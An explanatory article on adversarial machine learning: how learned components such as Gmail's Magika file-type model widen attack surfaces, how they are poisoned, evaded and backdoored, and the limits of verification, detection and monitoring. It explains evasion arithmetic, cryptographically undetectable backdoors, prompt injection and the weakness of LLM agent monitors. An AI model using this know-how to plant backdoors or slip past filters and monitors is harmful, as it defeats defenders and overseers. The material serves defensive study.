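# How machine-learning components widen the attack surface of deployed systems, and the tradeoff between learning and resilience

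## What a learned component adds to a system's attack surface

In machine learning, developers make software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out rules. Such software now filters mail, flags fraudulent payments, recognises faces and monitors networks for intruders, and in each case someone has a reason to want it to fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people attack models and how designers can resist those attacks. Much of its early work concerned spam filters and intrusion detectors, which have faced attackers from the start.

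A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence the system or extract information from it. In ordinary software, these include login pages, network ports and the servers that deliver updates. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules someone wrote. Accuracy is how often a model is right on ordinary, untampered inputs. Robustness is how well it keeps working on inputs chosen to deceive it. Resilience is how well the whole system limits damage and recovers when an attack on one part succeeds.

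Gmail's defence against malicious attachments shows that a learned component can be accurate without being robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a model that identifies each file's type so that Gmail can send the file to a scanner specialising in that type. Google reported a 12 percent improvement over the earlier rule-based tools at identifying file types, and 11 percent more files reached the specialised scanners for malicious documents. But changing just 13 bytes of a malware sample made Magika misidentify it in 90 percent of cases. The effect of such errors depends on the rest of Gmail, where other checks, such as rules about file extensions, stop some attachments regardless of Magika's output. Even with those checks, the researchers got a malicious PDF through to a second account of their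 own in a test that Gmail had approved in advance.

### A malware filter from data collection to retraining

The developers of a simpler filter, one that sorts e-mail attachments into harmless and malicious, first need a large collection of labelled files. Nasr and colleagues gathered 20 million files to train their own copies of Magika, using GitHub, where programmers share code, and VirusTotal, where people submit suspicious files. Outsiders can add to sources like these, so an attacker can plant files that train the filter to make mistakes, which is called poisoning. An attacker could also tamper with the labels. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, mention an attacker who takes a job as a labeller, though they think it hard to do enough damage that way without getting caught.

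Training turns the labelled files into parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. At this stage, an attacker can target the training code, the third-party libraries it calls, and any ready-made model the developers started from. A contractor the company pays to do the training can access all of these.

A released model is a file that the company copies to its servers or its customers' machines. An attacker could tamper with that file, but may only need to read it. When Nasr and colleagues began their work, Google's open-source version of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so anyone could study Gmail's component. Antivirus firms that sell to home users are similarly exposed, because any buyer can reverse-engineer the product.

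Once deployed, the filter accepts input from anyone who can send an e-mail. An attacker can submit a deceptive input, which is a file altered so that the trained model misjudges it. The attacker can also send a series of files and learn about the filter from which ones arrive and which are refused. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that an attacker who knows which learning algorithm a system uses may need only a few well-chosen probes to work out its state.

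Developers also retrain the filter as malware changes and the old training set goes out of date. They use files the filter has processed in service, some of which came from attackers. In online learning, the filter updates itself continually, so attackers' files can influence it sooner. Barreno and colleagues warned that an attacker who shifts such a learner gradually may be difficult to detect.

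Not every learned component has all these openings, so the attack surface has to be mapped separately for each system. Herpig, in *Attack Surface of Machine Learning*, divides the surface into the training environment, the deployment environment and the outside world, and points out that a model that learns only after deployment has no earlier training set to poison.

### Classifying the attacks

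Barreno and colleagues proposed an early classification of attacks on learning systems, and its main distinctions are still used. Their main example was an intrusion detection system, software that labels each event on a network as normal or as an intrusion. They called an attack causative if it alters the training, and exploratory if it only probes the learner or analyses it offline. They also classified attacks by how specific the attacker's goal is, on a continuous range from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attack aims to get one chosen exploit past the detector, while an indiscriminate attack aims to get any exploit past it.

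Their last distinction, based on the harm done, was between attacks on integrity, which make intrusions pass as normal, and attacks on availability, which cause so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes useless. An attack on availability can also help intrusions get through. For example, an attacker might make the detector block legitimate web connections, hoping that a frustrated administrator will switch it off.

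The current reference taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Besides attacks on integrity and availability, it includes attacks on privacy, which older security taxonomies call confidentiality. These cover theft of the model as well as leaks of its training data. For generative systems, such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds a further goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round a developer's restrictions on a model. For the malware filter, stage and goal combine as follows.

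| Attacker's goal | During training | On the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Planted samples teach the filter that one family of malware is harmless | An altered file passes as harmless |
| Availability | Planted samples cause so many false alarms that staff turn the filter off | Inputs that demand unusual amounts of computation slow the service down |
| Confidentiality | NIST's list for predictive models has no entry here | Queries reveal what was in the training data, or yield a copy of the model |

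A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker usually has to influence the model's training and later put the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training and the input.

NIST defines an attacker's capabilities as what they can change or reach: training data, labels, source code, the model itself, the inputs at the time of use, or only the ability to submit queries. It classifies the attacker's knowledge separately, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows almost nothing and uses the system's normal interface. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its parameters. Researchers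 study white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test, and Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows the model's details. Nasr and colleagues succeeded about 90 percent of the time by changing ten bytes when they had Magika's exact parameters. Ten bytes succeeded 35 percent of the time when they prepared the altered files on a single copy that differed from the target only in the randomness of its training. Raff and colleagues cite a similar drop in other work, from 100 percent with full knowledge to 33 percent or less under realistic conditions. But secrecy protects a model less than these figures suggest, because Nasr and colleagues recovered much of their lost success rate by training more copies and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. An attacker with public training code, similar data and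 enough computing power can therefore make up for much of the missing knowledge.

### Coding errors and learned weaknesses

A coding error makes a program behave differently from what its author intended. Once someone finds the error, a programmer can correct the code and release an update without taking any functionality away from honest users. A learned component may have a weakness even when it works as intended.

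Suppose the malware filter has learned that files containing certain text from well-known commercial programs are nearly always harmless. This is true in the training data, and a filter that ignored it would raise more false alarms. It stops being true when someone deliberately adds the text to malware. Something similar happened to Cylance, an antivirus product with a learned detector. According to Raff and colleagues, outsiders reverse-engineered the product and found that material associated with trusted software could make malicious files pass as benign. They describe this as a rediscovery of an old trick against spam filters, in which the sender pads a message with innocent words.

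Cylance could not simply delete the association its model had learned, because the association was useful. Learned models in general have this problem. Raff and colleagues explain that standard models learn correlations that help prediction without reflecting any cause, and that a robust model has to give some of these up, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) make the point about language models in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*: "The vulnerability isn't a defect—it's the feature working correctly." Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language.

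Barreno and colleagues had already written a version of this tension as a formula. A learner chooses, from the functions f available to it, the one that minimises

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f).

The sum measures how badly f fits the training examples, where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label. J(f) penalizes functions that are complicated or that stray from what the designers believed beforehand, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With a small λ, the learner follows the data closely, including any data an attacker has supplied. No value of λ gives both full adaptability and full resistance, because a large λ reduces the influence of honest data along with the attacker's, and the learner then adapts less readily when the world changes.

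Engineers can make learned components harder to attack. Google has put a hardened version of Magika into Gmail, against which even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, and engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, so a newly discovered attack may defeat them.

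### Will attackers bother with the model?

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2020) doubted that attacks on learned components would matter much in practice. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that an image classifier took for a gun, and Schneier asked why anyone would go to that trouble when an intruder could break into the computer and swap the labels "turtle" and "gun". Every learned component runs as software on a networked machine. Schneier expected the same pattern as in cryptography, where academics break ciphers with ingenious mathematics while real attackers mostly exploit the weaker software around them.

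Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reported that actual attackers subvert learned systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the defences academics propose. A gradient shows how to alter an input to change a model's answer most efficiently. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection, repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients to escape detection. Raff and colleagues add that malware authors can hide a program's contents with off-the-shelf "packing" tools, which is easier than working out how to deceive a model. In their review of eight supposedly real-world cases, robust models looked most worthwhile when a break-in had already exposed the model or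 its data, and when the company shipped the model to customers who could dissect it.

This is a good argument against assuming that attackers behave like researchers. It is a weaker argument against worrying about the learned component, because attackers can exploit one without computing gradients or doing any other mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case from Apruzzese's team in which a commercial detector of phishing pages marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. About 100 were deliberate attempts at evasion, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition steps in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Raff and colleagues left out of their review any case that relied on human effort alone, such as Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that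 Twitter users taught to post racist messages. That is a fair choice if the question is whether a robust model is worthwhile, but it excludes many of the cases in which people have successfully manipulated a learned component.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the six most-studied attacks with how 271 industrial practitioners use AI. The survey found that the assumptions behind all six attacks hold somewhere in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more access than is usual.

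A learned component adds routes of attack without removing any. Herpig observes that most conventional attacks, such as bribing an insider or flooding a service, also work on machine learning, which adds weaknesses of its own. Sometimes a new route also takes less effort. Malware normally needs laborious disguise to get past a specialised scanner, but Nasr and colleagues argue that misleading the component that chooses the scanner was easier.

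Schneier acknowledged in 2020 that attacking a model through its normal inputs is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, and that it may scale better than hacking computers one at a time. Schneier also expected the science to settle down, as cryptography's had, and leave the surrounding software as the weak point, but is no longer that optimistic about language models. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) write that current technology offers no fix for prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that a language model reads and the model treats that text as an instruction.

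### The mix of incidents in 2025 and 2026

IBM's annual study of data breaches (2025) found that 13 percent of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97 percent of those organisations had lacked proper access controls for AI. According to ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*, the breaches most often came through the supply chain rather than a direct attack, for example through a compromised app, plug-in or API (an interface through which programs call one another).

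A year later the share had grown. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. Roughly one in five had suffered one involving AI, and 92 percent of those lacked proper access controls. IBM traces many of the incidents to compromised APIs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services, much as Schneier predicted.

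The finding that 92 percent of companies with AI breaches lacked basic access controls describes the victims, not necessarily how the attackers got in. Only 40 percent of all organisations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models and data. If the two figures measure the same thing, about half of the firms without an AI breach also lacked controls. The gap between half and 92 percent still suggests that controls matter, though less starkly than the headline does. Joos (2026) writes in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that the problem rarely starts with the model. The supporting evidence is that attackers got in through an API, a connected application or a cloud service at about one in five affected companies, which leaves most of the cases unexplained.

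Expensive attacks on learned behaviour do appear in the same data. IBM puts the average loss at $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and at $5.89 million for prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. IBM's researchers, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, call these "behavioral attacks" and say that recovering from them involves trust and governance as well as technical repair. Such attacks seem to be rare so far, however, and the average losses don't measure their frequency. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications. As the headline implies, the ranking is based more on how dangerous prompt injection is judged to be than on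 the number of cases.

Security vendors' reports also suggest that attackers mostly target ordinary software. TrendAI, a Trend Micro brand, found that attacks in the first half of 2026 hit the model's surroundings rather than the model itself, according to Moneycab's *KI-Angriffe treffen im ersten Halbjahr 2026 nicht das Modell, sondern sein Umfeld* (2026). TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 2,130 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in AI products for 2025, 34.6 percent more than the year before, compared with a 17.9 percent rise for software in general. AI products accounted for 4.42 percent of all vulnerabilities catalogued that year. In 2026, attackers exploited a vulnerability in LiteLLM, software that relays requests to language models, within 36 hours and targeted databases holding the keys to customers' accounts with model providers, according to Sophos' *AI Security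 2026* (2026).

These ordinary flaws also result partly from adding the learned component. A company that adds a language model to its product also adds the relay, the plug-ins and the stored keys, each with its own bugs. So the evidence for Schneier's objection is also evidence that learned components enlarge the attack surface, though in a way that has little to do with learning.

The counts probably miss some attacks on learned behaviour. A break-in through a server flaw leaves traces that investigators know how to look for, but a malicious file that gets past a filter is logged as harmless. Mixed attacks are also hard to count. Schneier and colleagues describe campaigns that enter through a language model and then proceed like conventional malware, gaining privileges, persisting on the system and spreading to other machines. An investigator who has to name a single cause could reasonably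 choose either the model that let the attacker in or the permissions that let the attacker go further.

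## Why learned behaviour is hard to specify, test and monitor

Investigators have trouble naming the cause of such incidents partly because nobody has written down what the learned component should do. Security specialists define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) applies that definition to AI. A login page has a short policy: nobody gets in without the right password. A malware filter's policy is that malicious files must not pass, but nobody can list in advance, byte by byte, which files are malicious, and that is the main reason to train a model.

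### Examples and a score in place of a requirement

The developers of a learned component supply a set of examples with the right answers, and a score, such as the share of examples the model gets right, instead of a written requirement. Training then searches for parameters that score well. Two models that give the same answers on every example get the same score, however much they differ on other inputs, so developers can't use the score to tell which one behaves as they intended.

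A model can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the collected examples but not reliably elsewhere. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, gives the example of an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies by whether there is snow in the picture. Suppose the developers have photographs of 500 wolves and 500 huskies, with snow behind 480 of the wolves and 20 of the huskies. A rule that looks only for snow gets 960 of the 1,000 right. It will also score about 96 percent on any photographs the developers hold back as a test, because they come from the same collection. On new photographs with snow behind half of each animal, it would get only about half right.

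An attacker who discovers the rule can add a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky to make the model misclassify it. The developers can collect more pictures of huskies in snow, but only if they have realised that snow matters. Hoffman points out that the patterns a model finds are often imperceptible or counterintuitive to people, which is also why machine learning is useful. The same mismatch between score and intention occurs when the score is a reward, as it is for agents that learn to defend networks.

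*Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, traces most attacks on models to the practice of fitting them to data without clear specifications. A malware classifier, for example, learns a boundary between malicious and harmless files, but this only approximates the boundary its developers intend. Deceptive inputs lie in the gaps between the learned boundary and the intended one. Better data narrows these gaps, but nobody can measure what remains without a description of the intended boundary.

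### Why testers cannot try every input

A file of 1,000 bytes can have 256¹⁰⁰⁰ different contents, a number with more than 2,400 digits. For a language model with a vocabulary of |L| tokens (the word fragments it reads), *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the number of possible inputs up to length n as proportional to |L|ⁿ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. A tester who treats the model as a black box may, in the worst case, have to try a number of inputs proportional to the total before being sure that a property always holds.

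Testers cannot try every input to a neural network or an ordinary program. With an ordinary program, though, they can read the code to see which inputs it treats alike. If a program rejects passwords shorter than eight characters, a few short passwords are enough to test that rule. Testers cannot tell from a neural network's parameters which inputs it will treat alike. Musser and colleagues add that some weaknesses depend on the particular training data in ways that are hard to predict before training is finished.

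Testing on a sample of ordinary inputs measures accuracy, but it is a poor measure of robustness. If a filter misjudges one file in a billion, a test on 10,000 random files will almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker doesn't choose files at random. Even tests that imitate attackers can mislead. Hoffman cites a 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences that had all passed tests against repeated attacks.

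### What a verifier proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof about every input in a stated set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task as follows. Given a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unacceptable outputs S, the verifier tries to show that

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S.

Often X contains one image and every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε, while S contains all the wrong labels. The proof then shows that no such change makes the network mislabel that image. It does not cover larger changes, other kinds of change or other images.

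Such proofs are hard because of how networks calculate. Most units in a typical network compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a network has one input x and two such units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is the first minus the second. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1, one can check two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second unit gives zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, the first unit gives zero and the output is again x, which is below zero. Each case needs only simple linear algebra, but a network with n ReLU units can have as many as 2ⁿ cases.

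Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It keeps separate variables for each unit's value before and after the ReLU, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only when this fails.

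Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that issues collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, so checking every case separately could require 2³⁰⁰ checks, or about 10⁹⁰. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. The researchers proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when that aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

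### What verification competitions reach

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and properties became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. Tools have improved considerably since Reluplex, whose original checks of ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes for each.

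The best verification tools now work with bounds. From the permitted range of inputs, the tool calculates a range that contains every value the first layer can produce, and continues layer by layer to the output. The final range is wider than the true one, so if it contains no unacceptable output, the property holds. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, and the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. For large networks, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verifiers are usually sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but there are some properties they can neither prove nor disprove.

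α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2026, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Its results on some of the networks were as follows.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
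| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of a verification question depends on more than the size of the network. VGGNet-16 is a large network, but some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel, which is a small set of inputs. A harder set of 60 questions concerned six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. The organisers chose many of these questions because a leading verifier had already taken a long time on them, and α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60. In another benchmark, transformers, the kind of network behind language models, had to be shrunk to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible, whereas current language models have billions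 of parameters.

The malware classifiers most resemble the filter in the previous section. The 121 proofs show that a verifier can handle networks of that size, but Ladner and colleagues do not describe the property, so readers can learn little from the proofs about real attackers. In an image, a small change to every pixel reasonably approximates a change people would overlook. Malware has no equally natural measure of distance, because an author can rewrite or pad much of a file without changing what the program does.

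The sentence classifiers have a similar problem. Their designers wanted each network to keep its answer when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning. No formula describes all such rephrasings, so the designers generated some, converted each into a list of 30 numbers with a language model, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier then checked every point in the box, so the proof is exact for the box. But the box was built from examples and only approximates the set of valid rephrasings. Some of its points may correspond to no sentence, and rephrasings that nobody generated may fall outside it.

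Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. A case very close to the boundary can therefore come out differently on real hardware. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

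### Repairs that change behaviour elsewhere

When testers do find a fault, repairing it can cause new ones. Machine-learning engineers have a saying, "changing anything changes everything". Training sets the weight of each signal in a model based on all the others, so if one signal changes, or developers add or remove one, retraining may alter the weights of all the rest. Changing the settings that control training has similar effects.

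Suppose the malware filter blocks any file with a suspicion score of at least 1. It adds 0.6 if the file is compressed, which hides its contents, and 0.6 if the file lacks a publisher's signature, so it blocks only files with both traits. The developers learn that attackers are stealing signatures, so they remove that signal and retrain the filter. With only compression left, retraining raises its weight to 1, because most compressed files in the collection were malicious. Programs that honest companies compress and sign used to score 0.6, but the filter now blocks them, although nobody intended to change how it treats compression.

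Engineers cannot trace such effects so easily in a neural network, because each parameter contributes to the answers for many different inputs. Hoffman writes that measures to secure a learned system often change its responses in ways that are hard to predict. Musser and colleagues say that fixing a weakness may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse on legitimate inputs, or may not be feasible. They expect companies to keep running some systems with known weaknesses and to look for ways to limit the harm.

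When customers share a model, data from one can also create a weakness for another. Hoffman imagines an antivirus company that protects a government network and updates its model with data from all its customers. If the model learns a shortcut from files on an unrelated network, an attacker may be able to exploit it to attack the government network.

Retraining also makes earlier test results less reliable. As with Magika, altered files that fool one copy of a model may fail on a retrained one, which can help defenders. But Musser and colleagues note that protective measures may not carry over between versions either, so a company that retrains every week would have to repeat its security tests each time.

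### Telling drift from a slow attack

Drift is change over time in the data a deployed model receives, which makes its training out of date. The filter's scores shift when software companies release new installers or employees start using another file format, and also when an attacker feeds it carefully chosen files. A monitor can record the inputs, the model's answers and, once somebody has checked them, its errors, but these records don't show what the sender intended.

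An alarm threshold does not reliably distinguish an attack from ordinary drift. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the average score moves by more than two points in a week. An attacker who moves it by one point a week will have shifted it by 26 points after half a year without triggering the alarm. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would detect that shift, but it would also pick up half a year of legitimate change. Retraining on recent files to keep up with drift would train the model on the attacker's files too.

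Even an input that someone has clearly altered may not be an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a face-recognition system to recognise the wearer. Some people wear them to avoid recognition, but most wear them because it is sunny. Evidence from outside the model can help distinguish attacks from harmless inputs. For example, an attack is more likely if most of the unusual files come from a few newly created accounts. A patient attacker can spread the files over many accounts, though that takes time and money.

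### Why detecting deceptive inputs is no easier than classifying them

In 2022 the computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved that recognising deceptive inputs and refusing to answer them is, in principle, nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, so a designer who finds classification too hard may not find detection much easier. Suppose a filter accepts every unaltered file and classifies it correctly, and either raises an alarm or gives the right answer for any file altered by up to a distance ε. Anyone with such a filter could build another that never raises an alarm and correctly classifies every file altered by up to ε/2.

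When the new filter receives a suspicious file z, it searches the files within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the detector accepts, then gives z that file's label. The search always succeeds because the untouched original lies within ε/2 of z. The file it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's guarantee covers it and the label is correct.

The search could take an impossibly long time, so it is not a practical way to build a robust filter, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that, for 11 of them, the reported success would imply a classifier that, even if very slow, was far more robust than any researchers had built, so those claims deserve suspicion.

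The proof concerns detectors that judge each input by itself. A mail provider that sees one account send forty slightly different versions of the same attachment has evidence that no single file contains. The proof therefore does not rule out catching attackers by their conduct, but it suggests that a general detector that examines only the file is unlikely to work.

### Backdoors that no efficient test reveals

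Backdoors place a stricter limit on testing. Also in 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. They considered a customer who pays another company to train a model and wants to check the result.

If the customer can only submit inputs and look at the answers, the proof applies to any model. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model gives the trainer's chosen answer to inputs with a valid signature and the normal answer to all others. A customer without the key cannot feasibly make a valid signature, so no practical set of queries will show any difference from a model without the check. The proof assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. An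 engineer who can read the model's internals might still find the check.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result that holds even if the customer can inspect every parameter and all the training data, but it covers fewer models. In these models, the developer draws the first layer's parameters at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest developer draws them from a distribution that looks random to anyone without a secret. With the secret, the developer can change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem related to modern cryptography, has no efficient solution. It does not extend to networks in which training adjusts every layer, which include nearly all commercial networks.

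This result also limits verification. A sound verifier never proves a false claim, so it cannot certify that a model with such a backdoor resists small changes to its input. If it could quickly certify a version without the backdoor, people could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So no fast, sound verifier can routinely certify these models, even those without a backdoor. A customer may still be able to protect against a backdoor without finding it. The same researchers describe a defence that averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, which weakens triggers that depend on small, exact changes.

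### Is ordinary software any better specified?

Most ordinary software has no complete specification either. The definition of a vulnerability allows for implicit policies because programmers leave many policies unwritten, and Musser and colleagues say that uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability is not unique to AI. Large programs are also entangled, so fixing one bug can cause another.

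The objection is strongest on specification, because much of the trouble with specifying a learned component comes from the kind of task people give it. A hand-written malware filter would have no exact definition of malware to satisfy either. Some learned components do have clear requirements. One group of networks in the 2026 competition included learned database indexes, which predict a record's position in a database and whose designers can state how large an error is acceptable. Other networks in the group have to give a larger output for a larger input. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in this group, on networks with up to 37 million parameters.

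Ordinary software has a clearer advantage in testing and repair. Even without a full specification, a programmer writes down the intermediate steps, and a reviewer can question each one. A reviewer would reject a rule such as "if there is snow, answer wolf" on first reading. When somebody finds a fault, the programmer can usually identify the lines that caused it and check which other parts of the program use them. Engineers cannot yet review the parameters of a large neural network or trace faults to them in this way, although researchers are trying to develop methods for doing so.

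### What interpretability and run-time checks offer now

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. If a tool can show that a classifier's answer depends mostly on the background of a photograph, a developer can find that weakness before an attacker does. But researchers often establish a finding for one input at a time, and it may not hold for the next. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to prove that a finding about one input also holds for all inputs in a small region around it. The paper applies the method to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. A check on the first layer took about one second per sample, but the tests on each layer used only five samples of text. This falls far short of explaining what a whole model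 will do, and a security team would need even more than that to approve a release.

Some checks run while the model is in use. One kind calculates whether an input is very close to the boundary between two answers, where deceptive inputs often lie. *Security and Privacy* describes this as very computationally intensive, and it requires a suitable measure of distance, which doesn't exist for malware. Another kind runs several models and treats disagreement as a warning, which helps only if the same input doesn't fool them all. The designers of the sentence classifiers suggest using a small verified model to screen inputs to a larger one. The guarantee would then cover only the screening, not what the larger model does afterwards.

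Developers commonly use a second language model to review the actions and written reasoning of language-model agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that language models are becoming harder to monitor (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. A company can use such a monitor to stop some harmful actions, but it cannot yet reliably estimate how many the monitor will miss.

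## Deceiving a finished model

A deceptive input works by crossing the model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one answer from the inputs that get another.

### How a small change crosses the boundary

Suppose a malware filter measures two features of a file on a scale from 0 to 1: a, how much of the file is compressed, and b, how much of its text matches well-known commercial programs. Training has produced the rule

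score = 3a − 4b,

and the filter blocks any file that scores above zero. A malicious file with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 scores 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, so the filter blocks it. If the attacker lowers a to 0.55 and raises b to 0.45, the score falls to 1.65 − 1.8 = −0.15 and the file gets through. Changes of the same size in another direction may achieve nothing. Raising both features by 0.05 gives a score of 0.15, and the filter still blocks the file. An attacker who knows the weights, 3 and −4, knows which way to move each feature. In a linear model like this one, the weights are the gradient.

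*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that tiny changes add up when a model has many inputs. Suppose every weight in a linear model is 1 or −1. If the model has two inputs, shifting each by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 0.02. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the same shift moves the score by 30.72. Random shifts of that size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.55. A model can therefore handle random noise well and still fail on a deliberately chosen change that is no larger, and which most people would not notice.

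Neural networks are not linear overall. To attack one, researchers usually compute the gradient at the input, take a small step, and repeat, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The 2014 paper proposed that networks behave almost linearly around any one input, in which case the arithmetic above would describe them fairly well too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that lead to deceptive inputs. Small changes do add up, but that can't fully explain why these inputs deceive networks.

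### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced deceptive inputs to patterns that do predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse. They use "feature" for any number that a model could compute from an input. With two possible labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

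for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over ordinary inputs x. In other words, the feature tends to point to the correct label. It is robustly useful if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero, where the minimum covers every change δ the attacker is allowed to make. A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training makes no distinction between fragile features and robust ones.

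Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers picked a wrong class for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on only these altered photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes, although people could not see it.

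In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on what people see would have mislabeled nearly every test photograph. The new model still labeled 43.7 percent correctly.

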